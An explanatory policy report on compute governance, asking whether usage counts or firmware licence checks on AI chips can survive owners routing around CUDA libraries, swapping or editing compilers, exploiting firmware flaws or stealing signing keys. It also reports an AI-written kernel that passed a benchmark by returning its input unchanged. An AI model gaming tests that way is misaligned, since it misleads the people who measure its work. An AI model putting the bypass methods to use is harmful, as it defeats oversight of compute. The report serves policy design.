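A programmer can also write PTX directly. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so for its V3 model, which it trained on H800s, a version of Nvidia's Hopper chips made for China. V3 consists of many specialised sub-networks spread over many servers, so the chips constantly exchange data. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for this traffic. It used customised PTX instructions in the communication programs so that these programs took up less of the chip's shared cache and interfered less with the calculations. This is far from training a model without CUDA, because the custom PTX that the report describes is in the communication code, and PTX is itself part of CUDA.

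DeepSeek has its own matrix library, DeepGEMM. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that most layers of that model need only 15 GPU programs to process a prompt and 11 to generate each piece of the answer. These programs come from DeepGEMM and DeepSeek's other libraries, and each combines several operations that a framework would otherwise launch separately. A count taken in cuBLAS would therefore miss most of the arithmetic in those layers.

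Some of DeepSeek's programs use TileLang, another open-source language for working with tiles. The compiler in *TileLang* (2025) converts a program into the intermediate language of TVM, an older compiler project for machine learning. The language offers ready-made steps for copying, multiplying and summing tiles, and lets the programmer adjust how they overlap in time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the developers matched TileLang's rules for simplifying arithmetic to those of Nvidia's compiler, so that TileLang programs would give the same results, bit for bit, as hand-written CUDA. A company that can check its replacement code this closely takes little risk in giving up Nvidia's library.

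Vulkan, a standard that works across chip makers, avoids more of CUDA. Its programs use an intermediate language called SPIR-V, the equivalent of CUDA's PTX. The Vulkan driver, either Nvidia's or the independent NVK, translates SPIR-V into instructions for the chip. The llama.cpp project uses Vulkan to run trained language models on graphics cards from several makers. Training a large model this way would be much harder, because the main training frameworks rely on CUDA or ROCm, AMD's equivalent.

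### Could the assembler do the counting?

Triton, TileLang and hand-written PTX all depend on Nvidia's software to translate PTX, so a rule-maker might move the count to that step. The translators in the CUDA Toolkit and the driver, which Nvidia's *PTX Compiler APIs* describes, could each insert an instruction that increments a counter whenever the program multiplies two tiles.

Putting the count in ptxas, Nvidia's translator, would cover far more programs than putting it in cuBLAS. Even companies that compete with CUDA use ptxas. Modular, which makes the programming language Mojo, builds it into its products. When Modular moved to the version from CUDA 13, its products lost support for Nvidia drivers older than 580, according to Modular's *Support for older NVIDIA GPUs and drivers in Mojo and MAX*. The company restored support by letting users set a variable that points to a different copy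 of ptxas. A chip's owner could use the same setting to select an older copy without the count, at least for chips which that copy supports.

The owner could also edit the program after translation. Nvidia publishes a tool that turns machine code into readable instructions, but no tool that does the reverse for recent data-centre chips. Gai, an independent researcher, describes one called F2Asm in *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F2 Linear Algebra* (2026). Gai compared readable instructions with their original machine code and worked out the encoding as a system of equations. F2Asm exactly rebuilt the code in all 3,225 test files, for Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Rubin generation. Gai wanted to make programs faster, but F2Asm could also help an owner delete the counting instructions and rebuild the program. It can't fully replace ptxas, because it doesn't choose the machine instructions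 or put them in order.

It is also hard to define what such a count should include. In one experiment, an AI model asked to add up the rows of a matrix instead multiplied the matrix by a column of ones, because the chip's matrix circuits are so fast. A count of matrix instructions would include those sums. It would miss a program that multiplies matrices with ordinary arithmetic instructions, though that program would run much more slowly.

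Putting the count in Triton would not help either, because a chip's owner could remove it with a plug-in. Version 3.7 accepts plug-ins that can change every stage of compilation, and a user installs one by setting a variable, according to PyTorch. A company that wanted to comply could add a count just as easily, without rebuilding Triton.

### How fast is the replacement code?

Avoiding cuBLAS would be unattractive if the alternatives were very slow. In *TileBench*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured their speed on a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips. They hand-wrote 45 common AI operations in both Triton and cuTile, Nvidia's own tile-based language, then tuned both versions and ran them on a range of input sizes. On average, the Triton versions were 2.02 times as fast as PyTorch's and the cuTile versions 1.58 times as fast. The Triton versions were faster than PyTorch's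 for 36 operations.

These averages include tasks such as sorting and normalising, where PyTorch doesn't use cuBLAS, so they don't show that Triton multiplies matrices faster than cuBLAS. But an owner trying to avoid a count could use slower code. If it ran at 80 percent of cuBLAS's speed, the multiplications would take 25 percent longer, which the owner may accept to escape a limit on training.

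Writing this code used to require rare skills, but AI models are changing that. In early 2025, *KernelBench* found that programs written by AI models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20 percent of tasks on an L40S, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Models have improved a lot since then, but some of the reported gains were false. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on almost 250 tasks on H200 chips, with five attempts at each. Under the usual test, the best model, GPT-5.5, wrote programs that were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. When the researchers turned on a faster matrix mode in PyTorch and tested the programs on more varied numbers, the average fell to 0.88.

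One of GPT-5.5's programs at first appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch. Its task was to replace negative numbers with zero, but the original test contained no negative numbers, so the program simply returned its input. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a program could look fast just by calling cuBLAS with the faster mode on. The count would still include such a program.

Models do better when they can test and revise their work. In *AI as a Compiler*, Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra translate Triton programs straight into PTX. After each attempt, their system assembled the PTX, tested it on random inputs, measured its speed and gave the model the results. The final programs ran at 0.83 to 3.34 times the speed of carefully tuned Triton.

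The table gives some results from these experiments. Attention is the step in which a language model relates each part of a text to the others.

| Source | Code | Compared with | Chip | Task | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Triton, by hand | PyTorch | B200 | 45 operations, average | 2.02 |
| Cui and colleagues | cuTile, by hand | PyTorch | B200 | 45 operations, average | 1.58 |
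| Zhang and colleagues | CUDA, by GPT-5.5 | PyTorch, faster matrix mode | H200 | Almost 250 tasks, average of correct programs | 0.88 |
| Costa and colleagues | PTX, by GPT-6 Astra | Tuned Triton | H100 | Matrix multiplication, 16-bit numbers | 0.83 |
| Costa and colleagues | PTX, by GPT-6 Astra | Tuned Triton | H100 | Matrix multiplication, 8-bit numbers | 1.61 |
| Costa and colleagues | PTX, by GPT-6 Astra | Tuned Triton | B200 | Matrix multiplication, 16-bit numbers, mean of five runs | 1.02 |
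| Costa and colleagues | PTX, by GPT-6 Astra | Tuned Triton | B200 | Attention, 16-bit numbers, mean of five runs | 1.24 |

Each matrix program cost roughly $5 to $12 in model fees. At $12 each, a hundred would cost $1,200, a small fraction of the price of a single data-centre chip. These figures exclude the engineers' time, and each program works only for matrices of fixed sizes on one type of chip. Still, progress has been quick. With the same budget for a 16-bit matrix multiplication, GPT-5.4's program reached 0.73 times Triton's speed, GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.97 and Astra's 1.00.

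Correctness is a bigger concern than cost, because random tests can miss subtle errors that could ruin a training run that takes weeks. When Costa and colleagues also required a mathematical proof that each program was right, the best matrix multiplication on the B200 ran at only 0.24 times Triton's speed, since the proof software didn't cover the chip's newest instructions. After extending the software, they could verify full-speed versions of ten of their twelve common programs. An owner could therefore have fast code for ordinary matrix multiplication and good evidence that it works.

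### AMD's chips and ROCm

Moving the work to another maker's chip takes more effort. *ROCm* is AMD's collection of compilers, libraries and other software for computing on its GPUs, and *HIP* is the programming interface within it. HIP's functions closely resemble CUDA's, so a developer can port much of a program by renaming the function calls. A tool called HIPIFY automates part of this, according to Jon Peddie Research's *AMD scales up its CUDA capabilities*.

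AMD's ROCm does not run Nvidia chips, so it would not help someone with 10,000 H100s avoid a check on them. But a check that Nvidia writes into CUDA does nothing on AMD hardware, which uses ROCm instead. If a law required a count on every maker's chips, AMD would have to write its own version, and the regulator would have to make sure both versions counted the same way.

A count in ROCm's libraries would be easy to remove because AMD publishes their source code. Users already replace parts of ROCm for ordinary reasons. Old instructions for ZLUDA, a program that runs CUDA software on AMD cards, include fixing a crash by building a patched copy of ROCm's compiler library and putting it where programs will find it. An owner could likewise build a matrix library without the count and use it in place of the original.

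### ZLUDA and SCALE

ZLUDA runs compiled CUDA programs on AMD cards without needing their source code. It replaces CUDA's libraries with its own versions, which use the same function names. When a program calls a cuBLAS multiplication function, ZLUDA's version passes the work to AMD's software, so any counting code in Nvidia's library never runs.

The history of ZLUDA, a CUDA translation layer, shows how fragile this route is. According to Tom's Hardware's *CUDA emulator for AMD GPUs Zluda loses funding with v6 release*, the developer, Janik, began it in 2020 for Intel hardware and abandoned it in 2021. AMD paid to revive it in about 2022, stopped in 2024 and then made him rebuild the code it had paid for. An unnamed sponsor took over in late 2024 but has since withdrawn, and ZLUDA is now a "weekend project". Nvidia's CUDA licence also restricts some uses of translation layers.

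SCALE, from the British company Spectral Compute, is a compiler that replaces Nvidia's and turns CUDA source code into programs for AMD chips. It comes with replacements for CUDA's runtime and driver functions. *Cross-Vendor GPU Programming*, a workshop paper on SCALE, explains that CUDA has no formal specification, so developers treat whatever Nvidia's compiler accepts as the standard, and other compilers reject some of that code. SCALE therefore has a mode that accepts the same code as Nvidia's compiler. Spectral Compute, which sells SCALE, advertises it as 5.94 times as fast as HIP on AMD chips.

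### Huawei's CANN

Huawei's Ascend chips have their own software platform, CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), which connects frameworks such as PyTorch to the chip, as CUDA does for Nvidia's GPUs. Developers can write for Ascend in a version of Triton, but they must install CANN first, according to Triton-Ascend's *Installation Guide*. Triton therefore depends on the chip maker's software here too.

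Huawei has published much of this software. GMT8 Press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026) reported in February that CANN's release was complete. In August, Huawei presented an open version of the intermediate language beneath its compiler, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend*. The US government has no practical way to add a check to CANN, and even if it did, chip owners could now remove the check from the published parts.

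Huawei's Ascend chips already run serious AI work. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, reported that DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026 with "full support" from Huawei's chips. This means the finished model runs on them, not necessarily that DeepSeek trained it on them. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) is stronger evidence because it describes further training of all the V4 models' parameters on a large Ascend system. The developers had to combine and rewrite several of the models' Triton programs to suit how Ascend chips move data.

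The next table compares all these routes for two possible counts, one in cuBLAS and one that ptxas inserts.

| Route | What it replaces | What it still needs | Does a count in cuBLAS survive? | Does a count from ptxas survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch with cuBLAS, on Nvidia | Nothing | All of CUDA | Yes | Yes, if Nvidia builds cuBLAS with it |
| Triton, on Nvidia | cuBLAS; Nvidia's compiler as far as PTX | ptxas and the driver | No | Yes, unless the owner swaps ptxas or edits the machine code |
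| PTX written by people or AI, on Nvidia | cuBLAS; Nvidia's compiler as far as PTX | A PTX translator and the driver | No | Same as for Triton |
| TileLang, on Nvidia | cuBLAS | Nvidia's compiler and driver | No | Same as for Triton |
| Vulkan, on Nvidia | CUDA's libraries and PTX | A Vulkan driver | No | No |
| ROCm and HIP, on AMD | All of CUDA | AMD's software | No | No |
| ZLUDA, on AMD | CUDA's libraries and driver | AMD's software | No | No |
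| SCALE, on AMD | Nvidia's compiler, runtime and driver | AMD's driver and firmware | No | No |
| CANN, on Ascend | All of CUDA | Huawei's software | No | No |

### What keeps developers on CUDA

Most AI developers still use CUDA because Nvidia has improved it for nearly two decades, and when a new model appears, the code for Nvidia's chips usually works first. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, found that AMD's ROCm ran DeepSeek V4 poorly in the days after its release. By day 26, AMD's engineers had made the model run more than 100 times as fast. So the gap can close within a month, but in this case that took a specialist team at the chip's maker. An ordinary company would have to wait for that team or do the work itself.

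Programs that run on another maker's chip may also run slowly there. Triton programs are portable, but *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* notes that they don't perform equally well on every make of GPU. *Xe-Forge* (2026), which uses AI to adapt Triton programs for Intel's GPUs, has to allow for differences in how the chips group threads and how much fast memory they have. When GPT-5 translated PyTorch operations into HIP for AMD's chips in *AMDKernelVault* (2026), 75.5 percent of its programs compiled but only 24.0 percent gave correct results. A much smaller model with special training got correct results for 34.0 percent. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so current models would probably do better.

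Large training runs also require chips to exchange data. Nvidia's NCCL library handles this within and between servers, and engineers have tuned it on very large clusters. Open alternatives tend to depend on a chip maker's platform too. ByteDance's Triton-distributed, which extends Triton to several GPUs, requires either CUDA or ROCm, and ByteDance Seed's *Build Triton-distributed* recommends installing it inside Nvidia's software package. Even after writing custom communication code, DeepSeek used 15 percent of each chip's processing units for communication.

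Custom code can tie a developer more closely to Nvidia. PTX works only on Nvidia's chips, so code that includes it is harder to port than plain CUDA. A count in cuBLAS would have missed DeepSeek's hand-written programs, but those programs also gave the company more code to rewrite before it could move to Huawei's chips.

This dependence on CUDA makes it hard to leave Nvidia's hardware, but it does little to protect a count in cuBLAS, because an owner can replace that library and keep everything else, including NCCL, the compiler and the driver. To benefit from the dependence, a rule-maker would have to put the check in a part of CUDA that is hard to do without. Nvidia publishes NCCL's source code, so an owner could delete a check there and rebuild the library, though NCCL might otherwise be a better place than cuBLAS to check a large training run.

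## Which functions must stay inside the device?

An owner can rebuild NCCL, replace cuBLAS and edit the kernel-mode driver because all of them are files on the host. A rule that has to bind the owner therefore needs some of its parts, though not all, inside the GPU, in signed firmware or in the silicon. The earlier failures show which parts need to be there, because each bypass relied on the owner's control over one particular thing.

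A usage allowance is a good test case because it needs more parts than a performance cap. Petrie's sample licence allows one chip to run for 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. The table lists the functions such a licence needs and what the owner could do if each one ran on the host.

| Function | What the owner could do if it were on the host | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification | Run a version without the check | Deleting code from Nvidia's published kernel modules |
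| Rollback protection | Return to a version from before the check | Miners who stayed on an older driver |
| Protected identity | Use one chip's licence on thousands of chips | The virtual-GPU bypass, which made a consumer card look like a professional one |
| Record of used allowances | Restore an old record and spend the same licence again | The running total that a driver would have to store on the host |
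| Meter | Set the count back, or do work that it misses | Multiplication code that never calls cuBLAS |
| Power to halt or slow the chip | Ignore the result of the check | The mining limiter, which ended when the driver stopped slowing the card |

These functions also have to connect with each other inside the chip. A firmware meter achieves nothing if the driver reads it and decides whether to stop the GPU. Putting the counter on the chip isn't enough either. AI chips already count memory accesses and arithmetic operations to help programmers find faults, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset these counters.

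### What the host may carry

The rest of a licensing scheme can run on the host, including the software that applies for licences and warns the operator when one is about to run out. The host can also carry the licences, along with firmware files and attestation reports, as long as the recipient can detect any change to them. Petrie notes that at a site without an internet connection, the owner could collect the chips' identity numbers and email them to the regulator.

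An owner who can't alter a message can still delay it or throw it away, so a missing message must never help the owner. A regulator who wants to be able to shut chips down should therefore issue licences that expire, because a chip that doesn't receive a new one stops. If the regulator relied on orders to stop instead, the owner could keep the chip running by not delivering them.

The chip also shouldn't rely on the host for facts it needs, such as the date. An expiry date on a licence is useless if the host can supply a false date. O'Gara and colleagues suggest including a real-time clock in such schemes, partly because expiry dates would stop owners from stockpiling licences. The clock would need its own power source to keep running while the chip was off.

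### How an H100 starts

The H100's firmware loading already works this way. The host's driver delivers the files but can't determine what code runs. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the process by intercepting the start-up sequence that the kernel-mode driver manages.

The checks begin before the driver is involved. The GPU's Foundation Security Processor (FSP) first verifies its own firmware. On some boards a separate security chip verifies it as well. The driver then asks the FSP to start the GSP, as follows:

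1. The driver unpacks two signed files, a small starter program and the much larger Resource Manager. It places both in ordinary host memory and works out how much GPU memory they will need.
2. It sends the FSP a message with the starter program's address, its fingerprint, a signature and a public key for checking the signature.
3. The FSP copies the starter program and verifies its signature. If the signature is valid, the program can run.
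4. The starter program reserves memory on the GPU, copies the Resource Manager into it and verifies that too.
5. It directs the GSP to the Resource Manager's first instruction, and the GSP takes over the management of the chip.

The driver's code suggests that on Blackwell another security processor, SEC2, can do the FSP's part of this job.

Suppose the owner writes a hostile driver. The signature check stops an altered Resource Manager, and rollback protection can stop an old one. If the driver delivers no firmware, the GPU doesn't work. If it gives the wrong memory sizes, the worst result should be a failed start-up, provided the firmware handles bad values safely. None of these attacks gives the owner a working chip with different firmware, so the driver that delivers the firmware doesn't need to be trusted.

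This result depends on two details of the design. The chip copies each file out of host memory before verifying it. If it verified the file first, the driver could swap the file before the chip copied it. The chip also has to compare the public key it receives from the driver with something it already holds, because anyone can create a pair of keys, sign their own firmware with the private key and supply the public one.

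Nvidia developed these protections over several generations of chips. The Nvidia white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) traces them to the V100, which could authenticate its firmware. The T4 encrypted the firmware so that attackers could not easily search it for flaws, and the Ampere generation added the separate security chip.

### How the chip proves what it is

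Secure boot controls what the chip runs, but a remote regulator can't see what that is. Attestation provides evidence of it, using a private identity key stored in each H100's fuses. According to Nertney, Nvidia destroys every other copy of this key during manufacture.

The chip signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key, which it derives from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. It uses this identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. The attestation key therefore depends on both the individual chip and the firmware the chip started with.

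To request a report, a verifier sends the chip a random number of at least 128 bits. The chip includes this number in the signed report, so the owner can't reuse an old report. The verifier also needs a chain of five certificates that links the attestation key to Nvidia. Gu and colleagues found that two of them come from the GPU and three from the kernel-mode driver. The last of those three is Nvidia's root certificate, on which the whole chain depends. A modified driver could supply a fake, so the verifier discards the driver's copy and uses its own. It then checks with an Nvidia service whether any of the certificates have been revoked.

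A regulator could use the same system to confirm that a licence request comes from a real chip running firmware with the licence check. The regulator would also want proof that the owner has advanced the rollback counter. Otherwise the owner could install the new firmware, obtain a report and go back to the old version. Petrie proposes adding the counter's value to the report if it isn't already there.

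### Whom confidential computing protects

Nvidia built much of this for confidential computing, which protects a tenant (a cloud company's customer) from the company that runs the host. A chip rule may have to restrain the tenant, the host company, or an AI company that owns its servers and is therefore both.

Confidential computing leaves the important choices to the host and the tenant. The hypervisor, the host software that runs the virtual machines, can turn the mode on or off for each GPU, and the change takes effect after a reset. Gu and colleagues point out that once the mode is on, the tenant's virtual machine has all the privileges needed to configure the GPU. This makes sense when the goal is to protect the tenant, but a chip rule needs at least one setting that neither the host nor the tenant can change.

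The two aims also conflict over measurement. A usage allowance depends on a count that the tenant can't turn off, but the H100 disables its performance counters when confidential computing is fully on, because the counts could reveal something about the tenant's work. A meter inside the chip could satisfy both aims by enforcing a total without showing anyone the details, though Nvidia would have to build it separately.

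Nvidia's design and a licence scheme also differ over shutdowns. Nvidia's design doesn't try to stop a hostile host from cutting off the GPU, while a licence scheme has to be able to cut off an owner's GPU under conditions that someone else sets.

Confidential computing includes a firewall that hides the GPU's control registers from the host, which would help enforce a rule on the chip. Gu and colleagues measured the firewall's effect by reading the H100's full 16-megabyte range of control addresses, four bytes at a time. With confidential computing off, 7.94 percent of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned a value other than zero or an error. With it on, 1,042 reads did, or about 0.02 percent. A halt or speed limit that depends on a register needs this kind of protection in every mode the owner can select. The clock-speed lock that held back Nouveau shows that Nvidia can protect some settings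 in ordinary operation too.

A chip rule could also avoid most of the slowdown from confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the performance of the same B200 server with confidential computing on and off. With it on, running finished models was about 1 to 3 percent slower in a good configuration, and training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13 percent slower. The training slowdown came entirely from encrypting the data that the GPUs exchange, and the arithmetic hardly slowed down. A licence check doesn't need this encryption because it doesn't need to hide the owner's data.

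### A licence check in firmware

Petrie's 2024 proposal puts all six functions into the chip's existing firmware and memory. It is a minimum version that a manufacturer could deliver as an update, including to chips already sold. The chip checks every part of the licence file.

| Part of the licence | What the chip checks | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Licence number | It is higher than any number the chip has used before | Using a licence twice |
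| Chip's identity number | It matches the number stored in the chip | Using one licence on many chips |
| Allowance in clock cycles | It is a reasonable figure, for example not negative | Upsetting the meter with a nonsensical value |
| Regulator's signature | It matches the public key in the chip's firmware | Forging or editing a licence |

After secure boot, the process runs like this:

1. The chip looks in its permanent memory for a valid, unused licence. Ideally it can store several, so that work doesn't stop at every renewal.
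2. If there is none, it sends an error message and refuses to compute until a licence arrives.
3. If there is one, the chip records the licence number as used and then adds the allowance to its meter.
4. While the chip runs, it subtracts each clock cycle from the meter. At zero it halts and goes back to the first step.

In Petrie's third step, the chip records the number before it adds the allowance. If it added the allowance first, an owner could cut the power before the chip recorded the number, then restart the chip with the same licence. With Petrie's order, the owner loses a licence if the power is cut between the two actions.

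The regulator's public key is part of the firmware file, so the manufacturer's signature protects it from changes by the owner. But the manufacturer could replace the key in a later release, so the regulator has to trust the manufacturer to be honest and to keep its own signing key safe. Petrie suggests that a licence might need signatures from several regulators, such as two out of three. This would help if one regulator's key leaked, but not if the manufacturer's did.

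The design is least specific about the meter and the halt, because both depend on chip details that manufacturers don't publish. Petrie recommends comparing several clocks or meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree. He would also tie the check to an operation the chip must perform often, so that a program can't avoid it. O'Gara and colleagues add that instead of halting completely, the chip could restrict a single capability, such as moving data to and from memory, or drop to a lower speed. As a commercial precedent, they cite Intel On Demand, which already requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain chip functions.

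Petrie concludes that the H100 probably has the security features the design can't do without, based on an Nvidia product brief that describes secure boot with rollback protection. He doesn't know how much protected memory is left for recording licences. The H100 has no sealed log of its use, so the meter would have to be added. His rough estimate is that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six.

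### How long each licence has to last

The sample allowance of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles lasts 6.8 days on a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second, and 5.8 days at 2 billion. It would last 6.6 days at the top speed NVIDIA gives for the H100 PCIe, 1.755 billion, and 10.3 days at that card's base speed of 1.125 billion. An owner can't gain computing power by slowing the clock, because the chip would still complete the same number of cycles.

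The record of used licences is a tighter constraint. The safest place for it is the type of one-use fuse memory that protects the firmware version, but Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. If every licence uses up one bit, the chip's working life divided by the number of spare bits gives the average time each licence has to cover. For a chip that runs for five years, or 1,826 days, at the H100's top speed, the figures are:

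| Spare fuse bits | Days per licence | Cycles per licence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91 | 13.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 50 | 37 | 5.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 100 | 18 | 2.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 300 | 6 | 0.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> |

With 100 spare bits, each licence has to last about 18 days, almost three times as long as the sample licence. If the regulator issued licences as short as the sample, the chip would use up its fuses in less than two years.

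Restarts use up the fuse bits faster, because a chip in Petrie's design loses the rest of its current allowance when the power goes off and has to use another bit when it restarts. A chip with 18-day licences that lost power every nine days would run out of bits after two and a half years. The regulator could issue longer licences, but then a stolen chip would also keep working for longer.

One way to relax the limit is for the chip to save the meter's reading in flash memory, which allows many more updates than fuses do. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that saves the reading every hour and has a capacitor that stores enough charge to save it once more when the power fails. However, flash memory is normally easy to rewrite, so the manufacturer would have to prevent the owner from altering it.

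The other way needs no record of past licences. Each time the chip starts, it creates a request containing a random number, which the owner sends to the regulator to sign. An old reply doesn't match a new request, so the owner can't reuse it. The chip no longer needs fuses for this purpose, but it can't start without a reply from the regulator. An outage at the regulator could leave thousands of chips idle after a power cut.

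### Fixed caps need fewer functions

A permanent speed limit needs few of these functions, because the chip has nothing to count and no permission to check. Recognising forbidden work needs a different set, shown in the next table.

| Function | Cap built into the silicon or fuses | Cap in signed firmware | Usage licence | Workload recognition in firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification | Only if firmware could override the cap | Yes | Yes | Yes |
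| Rollback protection | Only if firmware could override the cap | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protected identity | No | No | Yes | Only if some chips are exempt |
| Record of used allowances | No | No | Yes | No |
| Meter | No | No | Yes | Measurements of the work, and a method of interpreting them |
| Power to halt or slow the chip | Set once, at the factory | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Workload recognition needs fewer functions inside the device than a usage licence does, but one of them is much harder to provide. Since the GSP doesn't have access to individual calculations, its firmware might have to work from totals, such as how much data moves between chips. A developer could rearrange the work so that the totals resembled those of a permitted workload.

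A fixed cap does not have this weakness, but it slows permitted work as much as forbidden work and does not stop an owner from buying more chips.

### Reduced chips for China

Nvidia has sold AI chips with a fixed cap. In October 2022 the United States began to require a licence, which it would usually refuse, for exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a computing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits.

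The A100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip of the previous generation, met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800, which has the same design but slower links that exchange data at 400 gigabytes per second. Only the slower links kept the A800 outside the rule, since its arithmetic performance was still above the limit. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* lists 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 312 × 16 is 4,992.

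The wording of the 2022 rule suggests that a limit in the driver would not have been enough to take a chip outside it, because the rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the higher transfer rate. A chip that shipped at 400 gigabytes per second but could reach 600 after reprogramming still met that condition. For computing power, the rule used the theoretical maximum with every processing unit running at once, and assumed the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, so a driver that held a chip below its advertised speed would not have lowered the chip's score.

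Nvidia's public statement closely followed this wording. In AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, a spokesperson said that the A800's hardware ensured it would always meet the government's test and that it "cannot be programmed to exceed it". This points to a limit below the driver, but Nvidia does not appear to have explained how it works. The factory might have disabled a third of the links or slowed all of them by a third, and either would give 400 GB/s. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On China Exports* guessed at a lock like the one on the mining cards but offered no evidence. Nvidia's assurance carries some weight because a false one could have exposed the company to penalties under export law. But it is Nvidia's own claim, and the company had also said that nobody could hack the mining limiter.

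The 2022 rule also left open how to treat limits in signed firmware, because its notes don't specify whether a chip is "programmable" if only its manufacturer can reprogram it. Nvidia can change such a limit by signing a new version, but the chip's owner can't. A fuse or a missing connection would avoid the question, because not even Nvidia could restore the speed.

Nvidia took the same approach with the H800, a modified version of the newer H100. CRN's *Nvidia Revs North American Channel To Sell Workstation Version* puts the H800's transfer rate below 600 gigabytes per second, and Fudzilla's *Nvidia modifies H100 to sell it to China* cites a Reuters source who said it was about half the H100's. DeepSeek trained its V3 model without needing to break this cap.

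A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed what the government measured. It replaced the paragraph containing the 600-gigabyte condition with new ones, so the phrase about programmable chips doesn't settle how later rules treat reprogramming. The change effectively barred sales of the A800 and H800 to China, according to CRN. Chips that Nvidia had already delivered kept their slow links and fast arithmetic, because a government can't tighten a limit after the sale if nobody can reprogram it.

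## How well does enforcement in firmware hold up?

A manufacturer can tighten or repair a limit in signed firmware after selling the chip, which it can't do with a limit set by a missing link or a blown fuse. But the firmware limit depends on every version the manufacturer has signed, on the signing key, and on the people who can use that key. An owner who can't alter the firmware may still find a signed version with a mistake in it.

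### Failures that affect every chip

The purpose of moving a check into firmware is to leave the owner with only physical attacks, which take work on each chip. This will often fail, because a weakness in signed firmware is present on every chip that runs it.

If a firmware release has a flaw that lets the chip keep computing after its licence runs out, secure boot will still accept the release because its signature is genuine. Petrie warns that owners could exploit one such release indefinitely on chips they haven't updated to a later one. At the earlier example's price of $5,000 per chip, physically attacking 10,000 chips would cost $50 million, so their owner could spend up to that much looking for a firmware flaw before the physical attack became cheaper.

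Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies that found flaws in similar systems, the modes that AMD and Intel processors use to protect virtual machines. Fixing them took updates to firmware and to microcode, the low-level code inside a processor. Petrie therefore wants independent testing, since a manufacturer also wants to keep costs down and avoid disrupting its customers. He suggests paying researchers who report flaws privately. Once a flaw is known, the manufacturer has to release corrected firmware and raise the rollback counter.

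If the chip has no rollback protection, or nobody has advanced its rollback counter, the owner can reload the faulty firmware. Miners did something similar by staying on older drivers, although those ran on the host. Petrie proposes that the manufacturer advance the counter in the factory for new chips, and that owners of existing chips advance it when they install the licensing firmware.

A licensing scheme makes it easier to get owners to install a firmware fix, because the regulator can withhold the next licence until the chip reports the corrected version. But the owner can ignore this pressure if the flaw lets the chip run without a licence.

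A stolen signing key is worse than a flaw in the firmware, because its holder could write firmware with no check in it and the chip would accept it as Nvidia's. Rollback protection wouldn't help, because the thief could give the new firmware a high version number. Attestation might expose the change, since the firmware's fingerprint should no longer match Nvidia's reference values, but only someone who receives an attestation report could see the mismatch.

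The H100 product brief that Petrie quotes mentions key revocation, which makes a chip stop trusting a compromised key. An owner who benefits from a stolen key has no reason to install the update that revokes it, so the manufacturer has to prevent the theft. For the keys that sign licences, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends dedicated security hardware, approval by several independent parties, and different keys for different batches of chips. The same precautions would suit a firmware key. The Lapsus$ intruders reportedly took firmware source code from Nvidia. Source code doesn't let anyone sign a changed version, but the theft shows that outsiders can reach closely guarded files.

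Petrie points out that without stealing anything, an employee could hide a way round the check in an ordinary release or prepare a modified version for a particular customer. He gives no example from an AI chip. Either change would act like an accidental flaw but be harder to find, because someone has tried to conceal it. Requiring several people to approve each release and having outsiders review the code make such tampering more difficult.

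### Stolen identities and physical attacks

An owner who extracts a chip's attestation key can sign a false report that convinces a regulator the chip is running approved firmware, though extracting the key doesn't itself remove any limit on the chip. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from Intel processors in an attack called SGAxe. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the attack among repeated failures of SGX, Intel's protected mode for sensitive programs.

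Each H100 has its own key, so an attacker who extracts one can forge only that chip's reports. Nvidia can revoke the chip's certificate, but somebody has to notice the extraction first, and a good forgery looks like a normal report. Inspectors could look for forgeries by comparing some reports with the chips themselves.

Physical tampering can defeat a firmware limit, for example by interfering with the signals that a meter counts. Petrie accepts that his firmware design is vulnerable to such attacks. According to a report by the research institute RAND, quoted by Ansari, the H100's existing security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Nvidia's confidential computing is not designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks either. Gu and colleagues note, however, that opening a modern GPU to probe it is difficult and likely to ruin the chip.

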